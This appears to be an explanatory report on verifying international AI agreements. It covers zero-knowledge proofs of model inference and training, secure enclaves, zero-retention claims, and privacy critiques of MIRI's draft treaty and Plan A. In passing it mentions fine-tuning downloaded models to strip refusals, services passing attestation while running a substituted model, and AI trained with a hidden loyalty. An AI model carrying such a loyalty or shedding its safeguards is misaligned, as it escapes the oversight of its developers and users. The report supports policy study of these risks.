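Checking a proof takes much less computation than making one. The verifier needs about four seconds for a 188-kilobyte zkLLM proof and 19 seconds for a Sable proof about 700 times larger. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) warns that speeding up one part of the proving work with faster hardware may not help much overall. If a special chip made half of the work instantaneous, the proof would still take half as long as before.

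Accepting less certainty makes proofs much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof with a 7-billion-weight model in the same comparison. The protocol discloses some of the model's internal values and relies partly on evidence that different models produce distinguishable values. That may satisfy a customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model, but a government determined to cheat would look for a forgery that the evidence does not cover.

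### How many answers a verifier could check

At 803 seconds per proof, one GPU can produce 86,400 ÷ 803, or about 108, proofs a day, and 100 GPUs about 11,000. If an inspector chooses those answers at random and finds no violation, the sampling formula used for data-centre audits gives:

largest violating share at 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ 10,760 ≈ 0.028%

In a data centre that answers 17 billion requests a day, that share is still about 4.7 million requests. At Sable's speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 93,000 proofs a day and reduce the share to 0.0032%, or roughly 550,000 requests. Sampling needs few extra chips, while proving every answer from 200,000 chips at Sable's rate would take another eight to ten million.

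These figures are for models much smaller than the largest in use. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the time to prove an answer grew more slowly than the size of the model.

| Model (OPT family) | Time to commit to the weights, once | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 12 seconds | 74 seconds |
| 1.3 billion | 127 seconds | 221 seconds |
| 6.7 billion | 654 seconds | 548 seconds |
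| 13 billion | 1,270 seconds | 713 seconds |

The largest model is 104 times the size of the smallest, but their proving times differ by a factor of less than 10, because much of the work depends on the length of the text and larger models keep a GPU busier. The trend is unlikely to last for much larger models, because the prover must still do some work for each weight the model uses. FlashProve's 400-billion-weight model takes little compute to prove because it uses only about 4% of its weights for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts.

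Proving also takes longer when the same number of tokens forms one long text instead of several short ones, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four separate texts of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove one text of the same total length.

The proofs in these examples show only that a declared model gave an answer. If a treaty also banned certain uses, a program would have to screen the text, and the operator would have to prove that the screening had run correctly. If the screening program is also a large model, this could double the computation needed.

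### Proving how a model was trained

Verifying a cap on the computing power used in training requires a proof about the training run, which is much harder. Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that the proof would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training. At that rate, proving a 90-day run would take the same machines about 123,000 years. A system called VeriLoRA can prove one step of a limited kind of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-weight model in about 250 seconds, but training a leading model from scratch takes up to millions of steps, each far larger.

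Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed in June 2026 to prove only a random sample of steps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a description of the architecture.
2. During training, the chips hash the intermediate results of each step, and the auditor's network taps hash the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks a step. The developer reloads the weights from that moment, repeats the step and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the results match the hashes.

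The hashes form Merkle trees, in which a computer hashes items in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. In a tree of a billion documents, about 30 hashes are enough to show that a document belongs to the tree without revealing the others. The architecture also stays private, and the proof covers the rounded decimals the chips actually used.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's costs for a $100 million training run would rise by 2% to 10%, mostly from making the chips calculate in a repeatable order. The developer would also store recent versions of the weights, which take up 81 terabytes for every 100 steps in a model with 405 billion weights.

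Nobody has built the system. Its designers expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or traffic between chips inside one server. Leading developers rely on several of these methods, so a treaty that used the first version would leave much training unchecked.

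*zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of training with a proof that takes 41 to 59 seconds, a total calculated from separate tests of each operation. The proof covers one pass through the finished model, so the time it takes does not depend on how long the training lasted. For the same reason, it cannot show how much computing the training used, which is the figure most proposed limits refer to.

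### Secure enclaves and whom they require one to trust

A secure enclave avoids nearly all of this overhead, because the chips run the model once and sign a certificate identifying the program they ran. But the verifier has to trust the company that designed the chip and controls its signing keys (such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia), the software inside the enclave, and anyone who can open the machine's case.

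In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that defeated the protection of secure hardware enclaves. The makers say they do not promise that their products will withstand such attacks. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection it declares for its H100 chip.

A firm that rents computers from a cloud company can reasonably accept the risk that the company will attack its own machines, since the company would lose its customers if anyone caught it. Under a treaty, the state that hosts the machines has a strong motive to cheat and as much time alone with them as it needs.

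The software can also fail when the hardware works as intended. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes an earlier audit of six enclave-based AI services that found nine recurring types of failure. Sometimes a service passed the check while running a different model from the one promised.

An enclave can keep users' text hidden even from the company running the AI system, which a zero-knowledge proof cannot do because the company needs the text in readable form to compute a proof about it.

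### Services that let users check the operator

Some companies already use enclaves for this purpose. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for the user's device, and Kang names Tinfoil as another service that works on the same principle.

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes the usual arrangement for private inference. The provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the compiled program. The hardware signs a certificate containing the fingerprint of the program actually running. The user's software compares the two fingerprints before it sends anything, then encrypts the prompt so that only that program can read it. Public logs keep old certificates, so an auditor can later determine which program was running on a given day. In November 2026 OpenAI said it was testing a service of this kind, and Anthropic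 has published a paper on the subject.

Outsiders can therefore confirm which program handled a request and, if they read the code, what the program does with it. The certificate does not cover information sent outside the encryption, such as who sent the request and when, or protect against undiscovered flaws in the published code.

Miller reports that the software underlying several of these services has had only one professional audit, in 2025, and that none of the services pays outsiders to report flaws in it. Volunteers do most of the checking, and four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a weakness that could have let an insider at a reseller read users' answers. In November 2026 two providers disclosed that attackers had broken in through software errors while the enclave hardware worked as designed.

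### Can anyone verify that a provider keeps nothing?

Companies that sell zero data retention usually guarantee it only by contract. In November 2026 investigators sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets to see whether anyone would use the secrets, and someone did. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, then removed 125 connections from its list of those that keep no data. According to Kang, the provider MiniMax admitted that its security system had saved links from users' prompts and later opened them, including links from requests marked for zero retention.

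The fake secrets can expose only people who act on what they have kept, so they would not detect a ministry that quietly stored prompts for later use.

Certificates are better, but a certified program could still return a correct answer while writing the prompt to a log outside the enclave. Kang and his collaborators therefore tried to prove mathematically that a program cannot leak the prompt this way, and built two prototypes.

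The first prototype, Verity, runs a small model with 0.6 billion weights. Its proof covers how answers reach the user and what happens to data left in memory. A model stores intermediate results while it writes, and if the program reused that memory carelessly, traces of one person's medical question could influence the next person's answer, even if nobody had saved a file. The second prototype, Bastion, shows that an existing, unmodified program for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 cannot create, change or delete files and can write only to one private channel.

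A zero-retention rule can therefore be verified for small programs, as long as the hardware is secure. The software that serves a leading model to millions of people is far larger, and nobody has proved that it retains no data.

Combining zero-knowledge proofs with secure hardware might also reduce the conflict between zero retention and a treaty that obliges operators to keep users' text. An enclave could hold the text for an hour, produce proofs about a few requests chosen by the verifier, and erase everything. The verifier would rely on the proofs, and users would rely on the enclave to erase their text. If the host government ordered the company to install a program that kept more data, users' software would detect an unfamiliar fingerprint and could refuse to send text. But nobody has tested this combination, and a government that broke into the hardware could still read whatever was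 inside at the time.

### Who chooses the statement

Sun and colleagues imagine police checking whether a model's answers are "untrue, violence-prompting, or racist". Their system would protect the company's weights during the test, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as untrue. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include filters on training data among the claims a developer could prove. Such a proof could show that a model was not trained on instructions for making pathogens, but it could also show that the developer had removed every account of a massacre from its training data.

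Those statements concern a company's model, but an operator could use the same mathematics to prove that none of a particular customer's questions last month touched on a forbidden subject. The police could then treat a missing proof as a confession, as they could if citizens were able to prove that their messages contain no banned phrase.

A statement can refer to a list of forbidden subjects by its hash and keep the list secret, so the customer might not know what was forbidden. Treaty inspectors may need this secrecy, but a political police force would value it too.

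How much a proof reveals about a person depends on the wording of the claim. If the claim is that the declared model produced an answer, the result reflects only on the operator, because the claim is true or false whatever the user asked. A claim that the question was permitted is a judgement on the user. A treaty could allow the first type of claim and forbid the second, but inspectors could then no longer look for banned uses, such as help with a biological weapon.

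One compromise is to make claims about batches of requests. The operator could prove that fewer than ten of 100,000 sampled requests had failed a screening test, without revealing which ones. The verifier would learn whether the operator was enforcing the rules without judging any individual user. The operator would still know whose requests had failed, so its government could find out too.

Adding a new claim usually means changing the program that checks the proofs. If a treaty required the parties to publish that program and its fingerprint, outsiders could see when the claims being checked had changed. But as with inspection software, they would not see a separate order from the host government to a domestic company.

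## Proposed AI treaties and the charge that they need a surveillance state

Engineers who design checks for AI chips and data centres mostly leave others to decide what a treaty should forbid. Two groups have proposed answers. MIRI, the nonprofit that published Cankaya's monitoring design, released a draft agreement in November 2025 that would stop the development of more powerful AI. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China let AI advance slowly under joint supervision. Critics say a government able to enforce such plans could also watch nearly everyone who uses a computer.

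### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's researchers want to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, until someone can build it safely. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 20 times that figure. Companies could do training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations under monitoring, and people could keep using existing models.

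Governments would register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running continuously would reach the monitoring threshold in a week and the ban in about two years. Sixteen H100s equal about 48 RTX 4090s, which are high-end gaming graphics cards, by the performance score in American export rules. The rule would apply to almost no homes, but it would cover a university laboratory with three eight-chip servers.

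A limit on computing operations fails if researchers find ways to train the same model with fewer. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. To check compliance, governments could interview people who used to work on the banned topics, track where they work now, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that their proposed agreement would create "some pathways for authoritarian risk". They think the present course carries more of that risk.

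### Plan A

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of Plan A, summarises the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design or make AI chips, and the two governments would tell them to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check that they did. The governments would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for very large data centres, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them. Owners would then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could inspect the other's chips.

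Plan A's chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt them at any time. If the deal collapsed, each side could disable what the other had built since signing. Buterin's weekly signatures, by contrast, would stop everyone's chips together. Under Plan A, the two sides could also build data centres where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, suggests American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

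With these controls in place, the two countries would raise a limit on AI's abilities at the same pace. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts, and build superintelligence around 2040. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to an interview produced by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

Under the project's *AI 2040 transparency plan*, data centres that serve customers would have to log the work of AIs in dangerous fields, such as making chips or studying engineered pandemics. Other uses, including ordinary chatbots and legal or medical work, could run with zero data retention, though only AIs behind the frontier could have "true" zero retention. Guards would carry all the high-risk logs, and some of the ordinary conversations that operators had kept, to research data centres for safety researchers to study.

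| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Governments monitor clusters above 16 H100s | Governments track nearly all chips and can halt them |
| Users' requests | Existing models stay in use, and inspectors check that the chips do no banned training | Operators log high-risk work, and only older models get true zero retention |
| Home computers | Almost all fall below the threshold | No limits unless consumer hardware heads for about twice today's total |
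| Researchers | Some topics become illegal, and governments keep track of people who worked on them | Companies publish nearly all their research, and regulators ban the most dangerous directions |

### Bostrom's argument for preventive surveillance

Much of the dispute's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which predates both plans. Bostrom imagined that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make, so that anyone could destroy a city with some metal, glass and a battery. In any large population a few people would want to do it, and punishing them afterwards would not undo the damage. He concluded that such a world would almost certainly be devastated unless governments could stop people in advance.

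He sketched a system that might manage it. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software would interpret the recordings in real time, and officials would review anything suspicious. He did not recommend building it, and he warned that a despotic government could use such powers to entrench itself. But he thought that for some technologies the alternative might be worse.

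Bostrom separated dangers that any individual could cause from those that only states or other powerful actors could cause. Preventing the first kind requires a government that can stop its own citizens, while the second kind calls for governments that can hold one another to an agreement. Training a leading AI model now takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw as much power as a town, so inspectors can supervise it by visiting a limited number of sites. Bostrom's argument would lead to watching homes if a home computer were enough to train such a model.

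Plan A's supporters accept much of this. Alexander's summary says that once a university's hardware could train a dangerous AI, no agreement between distrustful states could work, and that never reaching that point could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two, before the problem becomes pressing. MIRI's draft would try to delay the problem by banning the research that causes it. Both treaties avoid home searches only as long as training a dangerous model stays expensive.

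### Chips and uranium

A specialist in AI computing who advised the US government on chip export controls thinks the danger is already present. Treaty supporters often compare AI chips to uranium, which inspectors track worldwide without much harm to anyone's freedom. He replies that uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can check that it goes only to power stations without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips serve everyone directly, much as ordinary computer chips do, so he sees no way to control their use closely without intruding on users.

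He spent months looking for a technique that would detect only the very dangerous uses and keep the rest private, and concluded that probably none exists. He supports some export controls and some identity checks on buyers. But he fears that whoever ran a strict worldwide regime would hold enormous power over a vital resource, and could use that power to make an authoritarian government permanent. He thinks this could be worse than the disaster the regime was meant to prevent.

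Inspectors could use zero-knowledge proofs and electrical measurements to verify a treaty that limits only training, without reading users' text. This answers part of the objection, but a rule about what people may use an approved model for would still require a judgement about the user.

### The comparison with controlled medicines

In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander answers the general charge by comparing Plan A's rules for chips with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and the pharmacies that buy from them register and accept inspections. He writes that the system annoys doctors and sometimes causes shortages but hasn't turned the country into a panopticon. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory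 annoyance.

The comparison works well for factories, sellers and data centres, because they are run by a small number of large companies and inspectors can count their chips without learning anything about the public. Alexander also points out that none of Plan A's critics seemed to mind when the Commerce Department imposed similar rules on chip exports in January 2026.

But the medicine rules also affect patients. As Alexander mentions, pharmacies must enter each sale in a database that doctors across the state can read. In Oregon, the federal Drug Enforcement Administration demanded patients' entries without a warrant. A judge ruled in 2014 that it needed one, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 2017. Police can therefore end up using a register of individual buyers, so a chip treaty is safer if its register covers data centres and not individuals.

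The medicine rules have no equivalent of the off-switch, because nobody can disable a packet of Xanax after it is sold. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of the plan, warns that each power could cripple the other's economy more or less at will. Its author added, in reply to a comment, that either might do so for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China, for example, might decide that its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, and cripple both economies. For people inside each country, the greater worry is that their own government would also hold the switch and could use it against critics, as it could use licences for individual chips.

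### What users type

The strongest objection in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* concerns users' requests to AI. Plan A would use network taps to copy the traffic of nearly every data centre for verification, and its scenario assumes that most business, engineering and politics will soon run through AI. The essay therefore compares the scheme to giving the government access to every file on everyone's computer.

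The privacy rules would cover little of this. According to the essay, Plan A would allow up to 100,000 H100s' worth of computing worldwide to run with full zero retention, 100 million with partial zero retention, and 100 billion with none. If operators used all three allowances, full zero retention would apply to about one-millionth of the computing.

The allowance would support more conversation than that fraction suggests. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day. At the same rate, 100,000 could answer one question a day for every person on Earth. That might cover much of today's casual chatting, on older models, though much of the largest allowance would presumably run robots and factories. The allowance would not cover AI agents that read someone's email, manage their money or work on their case files for hours, and those tasks reveal far more about a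 person than a single question.

Supporters reply that people's conversations aren't private now. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier because of violent posts, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, but managers decided not to. Alexander says the only way to end this kind of monitoring is to adopt Plan A, because it calls for zero retention in consumer AIs. That overstates what the plan offers, since the best models would not qualify, and software would still screen requests for misuse even where nobody kept them. OpenAI also already offers zero retention to eligible customers who connect their own software to its models, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

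Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, objected to the network taps. In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project answers that the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and can take control of a company under emergency laws. The taps would let the public and other countries see how companies train their AIs as well. Readers of the response pointed out that a government that uses those powers loses political support and may lose in court.

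Today American investigators with good reason to suspect a crime can compel a company to hand over conversations it has kept, but not ones it has deleted. Plan A would not give the government a new legal right to read messages, but it would make many more messages available under existing rights. It might also expose some to the foreign verifier. One of the plan's authors has accepted that users' information could leak from the machines that re-run samples of their requests, and called the problem an open question.

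### Phones and home computers

Neither plan would require a licence for a laptop. Alexander reports an AI Futures Project estimate that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Even a government could not do that secretly. The largest training run so far on scattered machines was about 0.1% the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised AI chips.

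The estimate depends on today's training methods. If researchers learned to train the same model with a tenth of the computing, 0.5% to 1% of devices would be enough. With a hundredth, 0.05% to 0.1% would be enough, and a criminal might be able to take over that many with malware.

Plan A offers two options if the total amount of consumer hardware approaches twice today's level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Governments could cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, which would work like a tax, or manufacturers could redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. A cap would not require collecting any data about phone buyers. A redesigned chip would restrict what owners could do with their own property, though only mildly if the chips were just too poorly connected to train together. If the chip instead had to recognise training and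 block it, every phone would contain a program that checks its owner's work, and a later update could make that program look for other things.

### Models that anyone can download

After 2030, Plan A would stop companies in the United States and China from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alexander says this is a real loss of freedom but has nothing to do with surveillance, because companies would stop making the models and nobody would search computers for them.

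It would still affect privacy. A person who runs a model at home sends no requests to a data centre, and a hospital can keep patients' questions on its own servers. Start-ups that sell private AI services, such as Tinfoil, can offer open-weight models without asking a large AI company for permission. Few people run their own models, but supporters of open weights argue, as defenders of strong encryption do, that if enough people use a private option, using it does not look suspicious and everyone else can switch to it when they need to. According to a letter Microsoft (2026) published in August, open models also give Americans more control over technology they rely on.

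The case for banning open models is that companies cannot keep safeguards on a model after giving it away. Anyone with modest computing power can train a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests. In 2026 the US government temporarily blocked one of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable, over fears that criminals would use it for hacking. Alexander expected open models to become as capable as Claude Fable within 6 to 12 months. He doubts that companies will keep giving models away if training one costs $10 billion.

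Plan A would replace open weights with open research, so that any company with enough chips could build a comparable model. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leading developer's computing power. Having that many developers would make it harder for one government to control what every AI says. It would do less to help users keep their questions private, because all the companies would follow the same logging rules.

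Kokotajlo has said Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban and with a much larger share of computing under zero retention. If so, critics could reject the two parts of the plan that threaten privacy most and keep the rest. He accepts that open models would probably help terrorists engineer a pandemic eventually, but thinks better defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

### Researchers

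Both plans would intrude more directly on AI researchers than on users, though there are far fewer researchers. MIRI's draft would restrict what they study and keep track of where they work. These measures resemble the rules for people who know how to design nuclear weapons, but AI research is a large, open field in which people often change jobs and publish their results. A register of people who understand the banned methods would also be dangerous. Iran accused the IAEA of giving Israel the names of scientists who were later killed. Whether or not that is true, a rival could use a list of AI researchers to choose targets.

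Plan A would make companies publish nearly all their research instead. A public database would log everything researchers did on the main research machines, and anyone could request more information. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up the appeal in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Outside scientists could challenge a company's safety claims, and a company would find it hard to train a hidden loyalty into its AI. Researchers would be under permanent observation, but only in their work on shared machines, not in their private lives.

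The drawback is that published methods help anyone secretly building a dangerous AI. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives very rough estimates of how much would leak under three options.

| Option | What researchers could do | Share of new methods that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | Work openly while the public reads their logs | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Come and go from a guarded site that releases redacted reports | About 47% |
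| Algorithmic security | Live on the site, unable to leave or send information out | About 14% |

A government could substantially reduce the leaks only by confining people. The AI Futures Project rejects that option because it believes that secrecy encourages bad regulation and that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects.

Some readers wanted stricter rules. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one argued that governments should criminalize spreading advanced AI knowledge and let only researchers with security clearances work in the field, citing the American secrecy rules for military radar. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and is generally bad for the usual reasons, but that he was open to the idea if it gained political support and someone could reduce the harm.

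Krier complained that "a cadre of elites" would decide which research was permissible. The AI Futures Project at first listed this among his misrepresentations, then removed it because the claim was too ambiguous. Under the proposal, American and Chinese regulators would indeed agree to ban the most dangerous research directions, but the public could see the evidence they used.

Limits on research do the most to keep a treaty from having to cover home computers, because they slow the discovery of training methods that need less computing power. They are also the part of a treaty that comes closest to policing ideas. The more governments relax these limits, the sooner they may face Bostrom's problem.

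### Would governments keep the privacy rules?

Plan A would enforce its main terms through mutual threat. If the United States or China cheated on training, the other could halt the cheater's chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that no such threat protects zero retention. A government could drop the privacy rules and keep the taps, the licences and the ban on open models, and its rival would have no reason to punish it for reading its own citizens' messages.

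The essay also objects that Plan A contains no real procedure for deciding what to forbid. In the scenario, a training practice becomes unacceptable when "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider it unsafe. Governments that bargained this way over training methods could do the same over forbidden uses, and users would have no vote.

Some critics go further and argue that governments carrying out any plan with safeguards will always prefer a plan with the same controls and no safeguards. Alexander partly concedes this, since he thinks a less idealistic government might ban open models and never require open research. But this does not always happen. Singapore's parliament limited police access to contact-tracing data after a public outcry, and Europe obtained overseers for the SWIFT searches because its parliament could block the transfers. In both cases, though, somebody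 with the power to refuse spoke up for the people in the records, and Plan A does not give anyone that role.

Kokotajlo accepts that the United States and China could start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version. He suggests the same may be true of every alternative, and argues that surveillance would be easier in a race with weaker agreements or none, because fewer companies in fewer countries would control the best AIs and the public would know less about how companies train them or how governments regulate them. He allows that one alternative could plausibly be less threatening. It is a near-complete shutdown of large-scale AI research, which the scenario calls Plan S and which resembles MIRI's draft.

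The comparison with a race is plausible on the question of power. If one company or ministry controlled the only advanced AI, it could read, censor or manipulate more than any treaty inspector could. Kokotajlo's claim is less convincing about stored messages, because a race does not oblige companies to keep them. Defenders expect companies with equally good models to compete on privacy, and European governments to insist on services that no rival can read. Critics doubt that those governments would protect foreign customers in the same way.

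A shutdown protects users' privacy better because the verifier needs to know much less. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* notes that governments could enforce one through declarations and physical inspections, without digital access to the machines. If existing models stayed in use, inspectors would also have to confirm that the chips serving them were not training new ones. Some electrical and network checks could do this without reading any text. The burden would fall instead on researchers, who would lose the right to pursue some lines of work, and on everyone who would have benefited from better AI.

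### What governments have agreed

Both plans depend on cooperation between the United States and China that barely exists. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, says the two countries' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted.

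In July 2026, AI developers asked for tools to pace development. Axios reported that after a summit in September the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, though Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

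None of these steps commits either country to inspections. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the two could agree to them soon, because even with good instruments, each side would have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, trust the people who settle disputes, and trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that the AI Futures Project itself rates much of the necessary engineering as not started or not on track.

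The reported commitments from September and November don't mention the privacy of people who use AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in 2024, requires governments to protect privacy and personal data throughout the life of an AI system. But China has not signed it, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. Most governments would describe verifying an AI treaty as such an activity.
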